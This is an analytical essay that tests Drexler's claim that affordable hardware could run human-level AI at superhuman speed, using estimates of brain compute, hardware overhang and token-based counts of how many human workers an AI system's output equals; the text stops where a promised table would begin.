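# Could affordable AI systems do human-level work at superhuman speed?

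## What the claim says and how the argument runs

In section 40.1 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote that with the right software "affordable systems will be able to perform human-level tasks at superhuman speeds". The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, published the work as a technical report. Drexler expected AI to grow as a widening range of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. He argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own.

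An "affordable" system here is one that runs on a machine a laboratory or a small firm could buy. Drexler's reference value is about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, the capacity of a machine for AI work that the chip company NVIDIA sold for $150,000 in 2017. A good gaming chip of that year had about a hundredth of that capacity, and a leading supercomputer had about a hundred times as much.

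### Computing terms

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second, and 1 PFLOP/s (a petaflop per second) is 10^15 FLOP/s. Building a model takes a total amount of computing, measured in FLOP, while keeping pace with a person requires a rate, measured in FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 1 PFLOP/s for a whole day performs 10^15 × 86,400 FLOP, or about 8.6 × 10^19. Researchers call that amount a petaflop-day, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the unit to report how much computing it took to build models of different sizes.

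The models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers from data, and inference is running the finished model on a task. Training often takes more computing than any other part of building a model, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. The separation of training from inference has no close parallel in people, who learn as they work. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report, pointed out that we call a child intelligent for being able to learn and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. One could in principle switch off the expert's capacity to learn and keep the expertise. AI developers routinely do something like this when they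 train a system, stop training, and put the result to work.

Language models read and write text in tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Some models also write tokens of internal reasoning that the user never sees. These tokens take computing and time too, so even a short answer can take a long time to produce.

The amount of computing a token takes depends on the model's active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. In many current models, these are only some of the total. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active per token. As a rule of thumb, which *Iris Content Guard* (2026) applies to several recent models, inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, or about 5.6 billion FLOP per token for Instella-MoE. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,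 a larger model, has 8 billion active parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, so it needs about 16 billion FLOP per token read and 32 billion per token written. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of computing systems for language models, gives both the inference and training figures and adds a term that grows with the length of the text.

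No chip does useful work at its full rated speed, and the fraction of its peak FLOP/s that it achieves in real work is called utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the peak of one NVIDIA B300 chip at 2.25 PFLOP/s, more than twice that of Drexler's whole $150,000 machine, but the Beam developers reached only 21% of peak, or about 0.47 PFLOP/s per chip, in the main phase of training. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a utilisation range of 40% to 70% for training the most advanced models.

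A 1 PFLOP/s machine running Instella-MoE at full peak would process 10^15 ÷ (5.6 × 10^9), or about 180,000, tokens per second. At 21% utilisation it would process about 37,500 tokens, or roughly 28,000 words, per second. This figure counts all the tokens the machine processes at once for all its users, so no single reader would see text appear at that rate, and it doesn't measure how long any one user waits.

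### Competence, throughput and latency

Suppose an agency has ten contracts to translate, and an ordinary translator needs ten days for each. If the agency has ten translators work in parallel, all ten contracts come back on the tenth day. If it instead uses one translator who works ten times faster, the first contract comes back after one day, the second after two, and the last on the tenth.

Throughput is how much work a system or a group finishes per unit of time. Here it is the same for the team and the fast translator, at ten contracts in ten days. Latency is how long one task takes from start to finish, which is ten days with the team and one day with the fast translator. A client with a single urgent contract cares about latency, so the team is no better for that client than one ordinary translator unless the contract splits cleanly into parts.

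Competence is how well a system performs, and over how wide a range of tasks, regardless of how long it takes. Working faster does not make a translator who misreads legal terms more accurate. A fast translation also does not determine when the contract takes effect, because the lawyers on both sides still have to read it.

"Superhuman speed" could refer to throughput or latency. Drexler analyses competence and throughput. For each machine task, he calculates the computing power needed to work at a human-like pace, such as ten images per second for a system that recognises objects. His calculation does not cover how long a single hard task would take from start to finish.

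### Why spare hardware matters

Drexler gives his reason for asking about hardware in section 40.2.1 of the report. An example with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose a laboratory writes software that matches a skilled person in the quality and range of its work, but needs 10 PFLOP/s to work at that person's speed. On a 1 PFLOP/s machine, it would take ten hours to do what the person does in one. The software would be a remarkable scientific result, but most employers could ignore it for a while. If it needed only 0.1 PFLOP/s, the same machine would do ten hours' worth of the person's work every hour, starting on the day the software arrived.

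Drexler argues that equally good human-level software could have very different practical consequences depending on the available hardware. Weak hardware might "substantially blunt the practical implications" of the advance, but the implications could be much greater if there is more computing capacity than the software needs when it arrives. He calls this surplus hardware overhang.

Other writers define the term differently. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page from an AI forecasting group, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software, so that a great many such systems probably exist soon after the first. The blog post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers have no agreed definition, and favors one based on how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs.

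The idea also appears in arguments about whether to slow AI down. Some people have argued that developers should press ahead, so that the smartest systems always occupy much of the world's hardware and no backlog builds up to be released all at once. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects this, arguing in part that intelligence probably has thresholds, in which case abilities could jump even while the hardware in use grows smoothly.

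Elsewhere in the report, Drexler writes that AI safety questions become more urgent if affordable, widely available machines can run superintelligent-level computation with more than human throughput. He sees "substantial reason to think that this condition already holds". If he is right, a shortage of computers would do little to slow the spread of such software once it existed.

### The five premises

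Drexler states three premises. The conclusion needs two more, which he leaves unstated.

1. Affordable machines match or exceed the human brain in computing capacity. (Drexler's own comparisons put a 1 PFLOP/s machine at about ten to a thousand times the brain.)
2. *Unstated:* human-level software will use that capacity about as efficiently as the narrow systems from which Drexler drew his comparisons.
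3. Training can be fast by the clock. (For those narrow systems he estimates hours to weeks.)
4. Developers can amortise the cost of training, which means spreading a one-off cost over all the later uses it makes possible.
5. *Unstated:* spare capacity can speed up a single task, and not only add more tasks in parallel.

From these it follows that, once the software exists, an affordable machine will do human-level work faster than a human does it.

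The first premise is about hardware, but the evidence for it comes from software. Drexler took systems that recognised objects in images, transcribed speech or translated sentences, and compared the share of a 1 PFLOP/s machine that each one needs with the share of the brain that similar work might take. Each system did one narrow task. Software that could do a lawyer's or an engineer's whole job might use computing more efficiently than these systems did, or far less efficiently. If a machine had a hundred times the brain's capacity by Drexler's measure, but general software needed a thousand times more computing than the narrow systems did for the same share of the brain's work, the machine would run at a tenth of human pace, a result that premise 2 rules out.

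Drexler's claim is conditional on "suitable software". If "suitable" means only competent, the argument needs premise 2 as a separate premise. The word could also be read to include premise 2, since software that uses a thousand times more computation than it needs is perhaps not suitable. That reading makes the claim safer but less informative, because it is nearly trivial that software efficient enough to run fast on cheap machines will do so.

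Premises 1 and 2 together establish throughput. A machine with a hundred times the capacity that a task needs at human pace might finish that task in a hundredth of the time, or it might run a hundred copies of the software, each no faster than a person. The translation agency could choose between these options, but a machine's owner may not be able to. Premise 5 is that at least some of the surplus capacity can be used to finish one task sooner.

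Drexler needs premise 5 if he means that AI systems would finish a given piece of work sooner, which is how most readers will take "superhuman speeds" in his summary (section 40.1). In section 40.6, he concludes more cautiously that substantially superhuman computational *capacity* will accompany software with broad competence. A hundred slow copies running at once could provide that capacity, so this version of the claim doesn't need premise 5, and "speed" here means work per day.

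Premises 3 and 4 answer the objection that cheap inference is beside the point if training is the real expense. A system that took twenty years to train could still work very fast afterwards, so Premise 3 bears more on how soon machines could take up new kinds of work than on how fast they perform tasks they have already learned. Premise 4 lets Drexler use the word "affordable". The $150,000 buys a machine to run the software. If every buyer also had to pay to train a model from scratch, that price would be a poor measure of what the work costs.

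### What the claim leaves out

Drexler gives no date for the software. This sets him apart from the older "hardware argument", which Anders Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). According to that argument, steadily improving chips will bring cheap processors with the power of a human brain by, say, 2040, and human-level AI will follow within thirty years. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) sets out a similar version, which allows two decades between the cheap hardware and the software and arrives at human-level AI before 2060. Both versions treat cheap hardware as a reason to expect the software, whereas Drexler says what would happen on the hardware side if the software came. Someone who thinks the software is a century away could therefore accept all five premises.

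He also sets aside the qualitative failings of the training methods of his day. The two he names are that the trained systems generalised poorly beyond what they had seen and that they needed enormous amounts of data. He compares only how fast systems learn and how much work they get through. He leaves out how long-term memories form, because he holds that people and machines organise learning in fundamentally different ways. He therefore considers the brain only as it performs a task and doesn't count what it learns along the way.

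Drexler does not treat these failings as permanent, though. Most neural networks in 2019 could not learn from a single example, as people can, but he reasons that software with broad human-level competence will be able to almost by definition, and he expects its training to be more efficient as a result. The condition of "suitable software" therefore includes a good deal of unfinished research, on how software learns as well as how well it works.

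## How much computing power matches a human brain

Premise 1 compares machines with brains, but manufacturers can quote FLOP/s only for machines. Neurons don't add or multiply decimal numbers, so any figure for the brain depends on a rule for converting neural activity into FLOP/s. Over the past thirty years, researchers have tried many rules, and their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s. Drexler avoids the conversion by comparing a share of a machine with a share of a brain.

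### A ratio of two shares

A program that recognises objects in pictures about as well as people do can be run at ten pictures a second, roughly the human rate. Drexler estimates that this takes 10 GFLOP/s, or 10^10 operations per second. On a 1 PFLOP/s machine, that is 10^10 ÷ 10^15 = 10^-5 of the capacity, so the machine could run a hundred thousand copies at once. If a neural system doing the same job would need a thousandth of the brain's activity, a brain could run a thousand copies. By this measure, the machine has the capacity of a hundred brains.

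In general:

capacity ratio = task share of the brain ÷ task's share of a 1 PFLOP/s machine

Drexler writes this as R_PFLOP = f_INA / f_PFLOP. INA stands for "immediate neural activity", his informal name for the brain activity that could serve the tasks of the moment. The task share, f_INA, is the fraction of that activity a neural system would need to do what the program does. Both shares are fractions without units, so the ratio can be calculated without deciding how many FLOP one synapse firing equals. This moves the difficulty to the task share, which is hypothetical because no part of any brain does exactly what the program does.

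The picture program is Google's Inception, which sorts images into 1,000 classes. Drexler reasons that the visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain and that the equivalent of 1% of the visual cortex might do Inception's work, which gives the share of 10^-3 used above. For speech he uses Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do and needs 1 GFLOP/s to follow one live speaker. He estimates that the relevant hearing and language areas make up more than 1% of the brain, and that transcription takes a tenth of that. For translation he uses Google's neural system at one sentence per second, and supposes that 1% of brain activity goes to vocabulary, syntax and idiom, not counting any broader understanding of the text.

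A fourth comparison comes from robotics. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina has about a million output fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 10^14. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, a 1 PFLOP/s machine has the computing power of ten brains. Drexler thinks a working retina is more active for its size than the average piece of brain, and that adjusting for this would raise the figure from ten brains to more than 100.

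| Task | Machine's cost at human pace | Share of 1 PFLOP/s | Task share of the brain | Capacity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 10 GFLOP/s | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 1 GFLOP/s | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 |
| Translating sentences | 100 GFLOP/s | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 |
| Retina-like vision | about 1 GFLOP/s | 10^-6 | 10^-5 | 10 |

The ratio drops below 1 when the task's share of the brain is smaller than its share of the machine. For images, the true share would have to be under a hundred-thousandth of the brain, or 0.01% of the visual cortex if that fills a tenth of the brain. For speech it would have to be under a millionth, and for translation under a ten-thousandth. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if activity were spread evenly, these thresholds would be about 860,000 neurons for recognising images, 8.6 million for translating and 86,000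 for transcribing speech, which is fewer than the 100,000 Moravec attributes to a housefly.

The main strength of Drexler's argument is that it holds even if his task shares are far off. It would fail only if they were wrong by a factor of 100 in two cases and 1,000 in another, all in the same direction. For the early stages of vision, he says it would be hard to argue for a share above 0.1 or below 0.001, and he uses 0.001 for Inception.

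### Counting neurons and synapses

The older way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its parts and work out how much computation each one does. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

The most thorough attempt is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gave most weight to an estimate of this kind. His shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, sets out the arithmetic. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on the estimates he finds most plausible, each neuron fires 0.1 to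 1 times a second. Spikes therefore arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. If modeling the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A separate allowance for modeling whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range.

Across that range, a 1 PFLOP/s machine has between 0.01 and 100 times the capacity of a brain. Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s, the capacity of Drexler's reference machine, is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

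Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match a human brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to building a bridge when you have one old bridge to study. You can count its bricks to find a number that is enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer. He also requires the computer to match the brain's ability to learn new tasks, which Drexler leaves out, and names learning as one of the largest uncertainties. However, he warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

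*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) takes a higher range from the same work, describing Carlsmith's methods as converging on 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. This range leaves out the bottom two orders of magnitude of his preferred range and includes 10^21, which he thinks is probably more than sufficient. The 10^21 figure is near a physical limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most roughly 10^21 to 10^22 ordinary FLOP/s.

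Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in 2008 how much the answer depends on the level of detail. Their roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain in software, estimated the computing power needed at several levels. Drexler converts three of these estimates into ratios of a 1 PFLOP/s machine's capacity to a brain's. The ratio is 1 if it is enough to model populations of neurons, 10^-3 if the software must track individual neurons and their spikes, and 10^-7 if it must follow the electrical behaviour inside the cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the roadmap's range at 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s and calls the requirement "radically uncertain", because researchers still do not know how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. According to the Open Philanthropy summary, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure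 for emulating the random behaviour of single molecules is higher still, at 10^43 FLOP/s.

Zanichelli and colleagues also give figures for the computation needed to simulate a single neuron, which varies widely between models. The simplest common spiking model takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain's 86 billion neurons. A model that follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane can take over 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for all 86 billion. Neither total includes synapses, which often take more computation than the neurons.

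According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave two estimates in a 2005 book. He multiplied 10^16 synaptic events per second by 1,000 calculations each to get 10^19 calculations per second for an emulation, but held that 10^16 would be enough to match what the brain's regions do. Drexler uses the lower figure, which gives a ratio of 0.1, and groups it with the estimates that match neural activity to digital operations. It doesn't fit that group very well, because Kurzweil chose the lower figure on the grounds that models of a brain region need far less computing than its parts would suggest.

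*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives a much higher estimate of between 86 PFLOP/s and 1.72 EFLOP/s (an EFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s). Drexler's machine would then have between about a hundredth and a two-thousandth of the brain's computing power. In their supplement, Ma and Guo multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. This spike rate is the fastest a neuron could fire, given the pause it needs after each spike, and they apply it to every neuron at once.

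With Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 per second, the same formula gives 9 × 10^12 to 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a capacity ratio of roughly 1 to 100. So nearly all of the difference between Ma and Guo's estimate and Drexler's comes from one assumption about how often neurons fire. Ma and Guo's second method gives 6.24 EFLOP/s, but it relies on a storage capacity calculated by assuming that neural timing carries information down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Neurons are nowhere near that precise. Ma and Guo's figures are best read as upper limits, which is partly how they describe them, and not as estimates of what a brain typically does.

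### Why function and mechanism give different answers

Two correct estimates of a pocket calculator's computing power can differ enormously if one measures what it takes to simulate the calculator's inner workings and the other measures what it takes to reproduce its output. Simulating the voltage in each transistor would take a vast number of operations for a single addition, which would make the calculator look like a supercomputer. A computer can add the same two numbers in one operation.

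Estimates from neurons and synapses resemble the first approach. They count the computation needed to copy whatever the brain does at the chosen level of detail, including chemistry that simply happens in the brain but that a computer has to calculate step by step. Carlsmith lists this among the reasons his range may be too high, because the same method would overstate the FLOP/s of computers that people have built. He adds that neurons are noisy and redundant, and that evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

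Moravec's total for the brain works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he wrote in 1998 is "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He had in mind efficient programs that do what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without copying individual neurons.

Drexler's claim is about doing human-level tasks, so the relevant figure is the computing power needed to produce the output. A machine that translates contracts doesn't have to reproduce a translator's neurons. If that were the only consideration, one could set aside the high estimates as measures of something else.

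But estimating the computing needed to reproduce the brain's output requires deciding what that output is, and the estimate can change greatly with the answer. For example, Moravec took the retina's function to be detecting edges and motion, and got 10^9 operations per second. As the Open Philanthropy summary points out, the retina can also anticipate motion, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different light. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells are 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers, though, and suspects that the networks use more computing than necessary.

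Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume, but scaling by neurons, synapses, mass or energy gives factors anywhere from 10^3 to 10^6. Moravec's estimate and the network models are both based on the retina's function, but with this range of factors, Moravec's estimate implies 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain, while the network models imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The corresponding capacity ratios range from 1,000 down to 1 for Moravec's estimate and from 0.1 down to 0.00001 for the network models.

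Whether Drexler's ratios are right depends on how much of the brain's activity matters to the tasks people want done. If most of it is cell maintenance, redundancy, or overhead from building a computer out of cells, the ratios are about right or even low. If competent work draws on many small functions that no benchmark has captured, they are too high. Neuroscience can't yet settle this. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, said that you can't tell whether a simplified model of a circuit has lost something fundamental without knowing what the circuit needs to do, and that nobody knows this for most of the brain.

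### Objections to the task comparisons

Drexler acknowledges that his task shares are personal judgements. He invites readers to supply their own from neuroscience, introspection or common sense, and argues that even loose bounds are informative. He also notes that his shares may be too low because he bases them on the volume of cortex involved. A region working on a task is probably more active than average, so its share of activity should exceed its share of volume.

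Carlsmith made the same estimate with different judgements, which provides the best available check on how sturdy the argument is. He started from a later vision network, EfficientNet-B2, which uses 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, the same as Inception. His first change was to measure the visual cortex by its neurons, which makes it 1% to 10% of the brain. (The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of all neurons in about 10% of the volume, so the cortex's share is smaller by neuron count than by volume.) His second change was to add a factor for the extra computing a network would need to see as well as a person does.

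Carlsmith's assumptions most favorable to Drexler, a tenth of the visual cortex and a factor of 10, put the brain at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s and the capacity ratio at 10 to 100. His middle assumptions, a hundredth of the visual cortex and a factor of 100, give a ratio of 0.1 to 1. His least favorable assumptions, 1% of the primary visual cortex alone and a factor of 1,000, give 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and a ratio as low as 0.003. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", but they don't look unreasonable, and the middle set is enough to overturn Drexler's conclusion for images. The favorable set isn't independent support for Drexler either, since Carlsmith took the approach from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and credits Drexler with inspiring part of Amodei's analysis.

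The factor for human-level seeing accounts for a different objection, that a network can match people on a benchmark without matching a region of the brain. Inception chooses among 1,000 labels, but people recognise far more kinds of thing. Networks of this type also fail on altered images that a child would recognise correctly. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning.

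Drexler's definition deals with some of this. The task share is what a neural system would need to do the *machine's* task, flaws included, so the visual cortex's other functions don't matter, and a poor program corresponds to a smaller piece of brain. That is a fair reply, but the worse the match between program and region, the less we can infer about the task share from the region's size, and that size was the only measured quantity on the brain's side of the calculation.

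The choice of program also affects the estimate. The blog post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* applies the same method to CoAtNet-7, a more accurate network that uses 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image, some 2,600 times as much as Inception. Even when comparing the network with the whole primary visual cortex, the post estimates 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, a capacity ratio of about 0.13. It concedes that the comparison doesn't hold up, because the network can't do such things as handle input from 120 million light-sensitive cells, assemble a scene from the eye's rapid jumps, or follow motion. In Drexler's defense, one could reply that the right program to use is the adequate one that needs the least computing, since the question is how little computing will do, but the answer then depends heavily on what counts as adequate.

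Another objection is that Drexler chose from tasks that machines could already do well in about 2017, which were bound to be tasks that needed little computing power. If a task needed 100 PFLOP/s, or nobody knew how to program it, there was no figure for computing power to put in the table.

The choice of task can make this comparison badly misleading. Suppose a person multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a minute, using a thousandth of the brain's activity. A computer can match that pace with one operation a minute, which gives a capacity ratio of around 60 trillion. Nobody would take this as a measure of the brain, because it shows only that brains are bad at arithmetic. The method works when the brain and the machine are both reasonably efficient at the task. Moravec's retina comparison therefore deserves more trust than its age suggests, since evolution and programmers had each worked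 hard on the same narrow job.

Drexler doesn't directly answer the objection that his tasks were selected, but he argues that several quite different tasks give similar results. To overturn those results, he says, one would have to believe that "a wide range of seemingly substantial perceptual and cognitive tasks" all use an implausibly small part of the brain. Agreement among tasks selected in the same way is weaker evidence than it looks. But the selection didn't wholly favour his conclusion. Brains are superb at seeing and understanding speech, so if they have a hidden advantage in efficiency, it ought to show up in those tasks. The comparison leaves out planning, invention and long chains of reasoning. Software now does a good deal of that work, and one can count the computing it uses directly, token by token, without a comparison to the brain.

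### What FLOP/s leaves out

A machine also has to store what it knows and move it to where the arithmetic happens. Carlsmith assumed ample memory and bandwidth, and warned that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers could match a person. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

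Drexler replies that his method already roughly accounts for this. He compares similar programs on similar machines, so if memory slows the small program, it will slow the large one in about the same proportion. This would be a good answer if he had measured the share of the machine's *time* that each task takes, but his figures compare reported FLOP/s with the machine's peak. At 21% utilisation, the level Beam's developers reached in training, each task would take up nearly five times as much of the machine, and a ratio of 100 would fall to 21. That correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. The larger assumption is that general software needs no more memory for each operation than the narrow programs did.

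Storage repeats the split between mechanism and function. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which makes 100 terabytes, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of a civilisation's computing, uses 1,000 terabytes. The supercomputer El Capitan has about 3 terabytes of fast memory for each PFLOP/s, going by the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give. A 1 PFLOP/s slice of it would therefore hold between a thirtieth and a three-hundredth of a brain's worth of memory. But scale up CoAtNet-7 from the primary visual cortex to the whole brain, as the blog post does for FLOP/s, and you get about 770 billion parameters. At two bytes each these take up 1.5 terabytes, which would fit. (Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a single copy can run, but that is a separate matter from capacity.)

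Comparisons based on how fast information moves around also disagree. AI Impacts treated each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one step along a network link, and by comparing the brain with supercomputers on that basis got the equivalent of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated the brain's internal communication and thought it looked no better than that of a single V100, an NVIDIA chip of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Drexler's machine would equal at most a tenth of a brain by the first comparison and at least ten brains by the second. Carlsmith reports both comparisons but did not check them.

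### Where premise 1 stands in 2026

Recent work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopts 10^16 FLOP/s as a convenient unit, but notes that estimates in the literature run from 10^15 to 10^17 and that the question has no canonical answer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This gives about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the tasks that are hardest to automate, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. Both figures are based on existing estimates rather than new measurements of the brain, so they show only what informed people now think likely. Both are also higher than Drexler's own estimate, and would give his machine about a tenth or a thirtieth of the brain's computing power.

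*GATE*'s adjustment also includes an allowance for software that is less efficient than the brain. Drexler's argument needs to keep that allowance separate, because it belongs to premise 2. Without the allowance, the model uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, and the capacity ratio is 1.

The ratio of a 1 PFLOP/s machine's computing power to a human brain's seems to be about 1, give or take a factor of 100. Carlsmith judges it somewhat more likely than not that such a machine is powerful enough to match a brain. Drexler's stronger conclusion, that the ratio is about 10 or more, depends on estimates of the share of the brain each task uses, which one could reasonably set a hundred times lower.

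His reference machine dates from 2017, but the premise is about affordable machines in general. According to the Open Philanthropy summary, about $200,000 bought 5 PFLOP/s by 2020, which multiplies every ratio in this section by five. At their rated peak, five of today's B300 chips would pass the 10^16 that Kurzweil proposed and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopts. Since 2019, cheaper hardware has strengthened premise 1 more than anything learned about the brain has.

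## How much computing human-level software needs

Premise 2 is that general, human-level software will use a machine about as efficiently as the narrow programs Drexler used in his comparisons. In 2019 no such software existed, so there was nothing to measure. Today researchers can give a general language model one of Drexler's tasks and count the operations it uses.

Drexler estimated that Google's dedicated translation system needed 100 GFLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, or 10^11 FLOP per sentence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion FLOP per token read and 32 billion per token written. If a sentence has 20 words, or about 27 tokens, and its translation is equally long, the model uses about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP to translate it, 13 times as much as Google's system. A model that needs 300 billion FLOP per token, a plausible figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, would use 1.6 × 10^13, or about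 160 times as much as Google's system. If translation takes 1% of the brain, as Drexler assumed, his capacity ratio of 100 falls to about 8 with the DeepSeek model and about 0.6 with the larger one.

Read strictly, premise 2 is therefore false for this task, by one or two orders of magnitude. That isn't very surprising, because a model that can also draft contracts and repair software has a lot of machinery that a translator doesn't need. But Drexler's argument only requires general software to be efficient *enough*, and we can check that directly by estimating how many people's work a machine can do.

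### Counting digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many human-equivalent "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's machines produce in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day.

Epoch's researchers estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models handle per day. The first estimate started from computing capacity. They estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s available for inference, each an NVIDIA chip with a peak of about 1 PFLOP/s. They assumed that inference achieves 5% to 30% of peak, which gave about 10^25 FLOP per day. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so they guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. It would then need 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion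 tokens a day. The second estimate used usage figures and gave a similar answer. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that calls the model directly, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

Human work is harder to measure in tokens. Counting the words people speak or write would miss most of it, because they think much more than they write. The researchers therefore used a thinking speed of 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which the researchers doubted.

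So they also tried a conversion based on results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and tests whether models can complete the same tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which is 3 to 33 times the thinking-speed figure. By this conversion, OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

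Epoch AI's overall estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, a 750-fold range. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens equal an hour of human work, which varies a good deal by task. For instance, GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* singles out the same quantity, tokens per unit of useful work, as poorly measured.

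For comparison, the researchers also did the older calculation, which divides OpenAI's computing by the brain's. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^25 FLOP per day is enough for about 100,000 brains. They say this is around 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but their estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

Part of that 70-fold gap arises because the brain calculation counts 24 hours of brain activity a day for each worker, while the token calculation counts eight hours of work. With eight hours on both sides, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers and the gap shrinks to 20-fold. In the token calculation, 7 million workers share 10^25 FLOP per day, so each gets about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s during working hours. That is a twentieth of the figure Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain, but it is well inside his range of 10^13 to 10^17. One would expect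 the token method to give a lower figure for computing per worker anyway, because it covers only the tasks that GPT-5 can do.

### One petaflop's worth of work

The same method applies to Drexler's reference machine. At 10% utilisation, a 1 PFLOP/s machine performs 10^14 useful FLOP every second. If each token takes 300 billion FLOP, the machine produces about 330 tokens per second.

A person thinking at 380 words per minute processes about 8.4 tokens per second, so the machine matches the combined thinking speed of roughly 40 people. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks imply 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work, and at that rate the machine does the work of 1 to 12 people. Both estimates count people working at the same time. Running the machine day and night would triple them, because it would cover three eight-hour shifts.

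Either way, the machine at least matches one person, but both inputs are guesses. The table varies them within the ranges given above and adds DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as an example of a more economical model.

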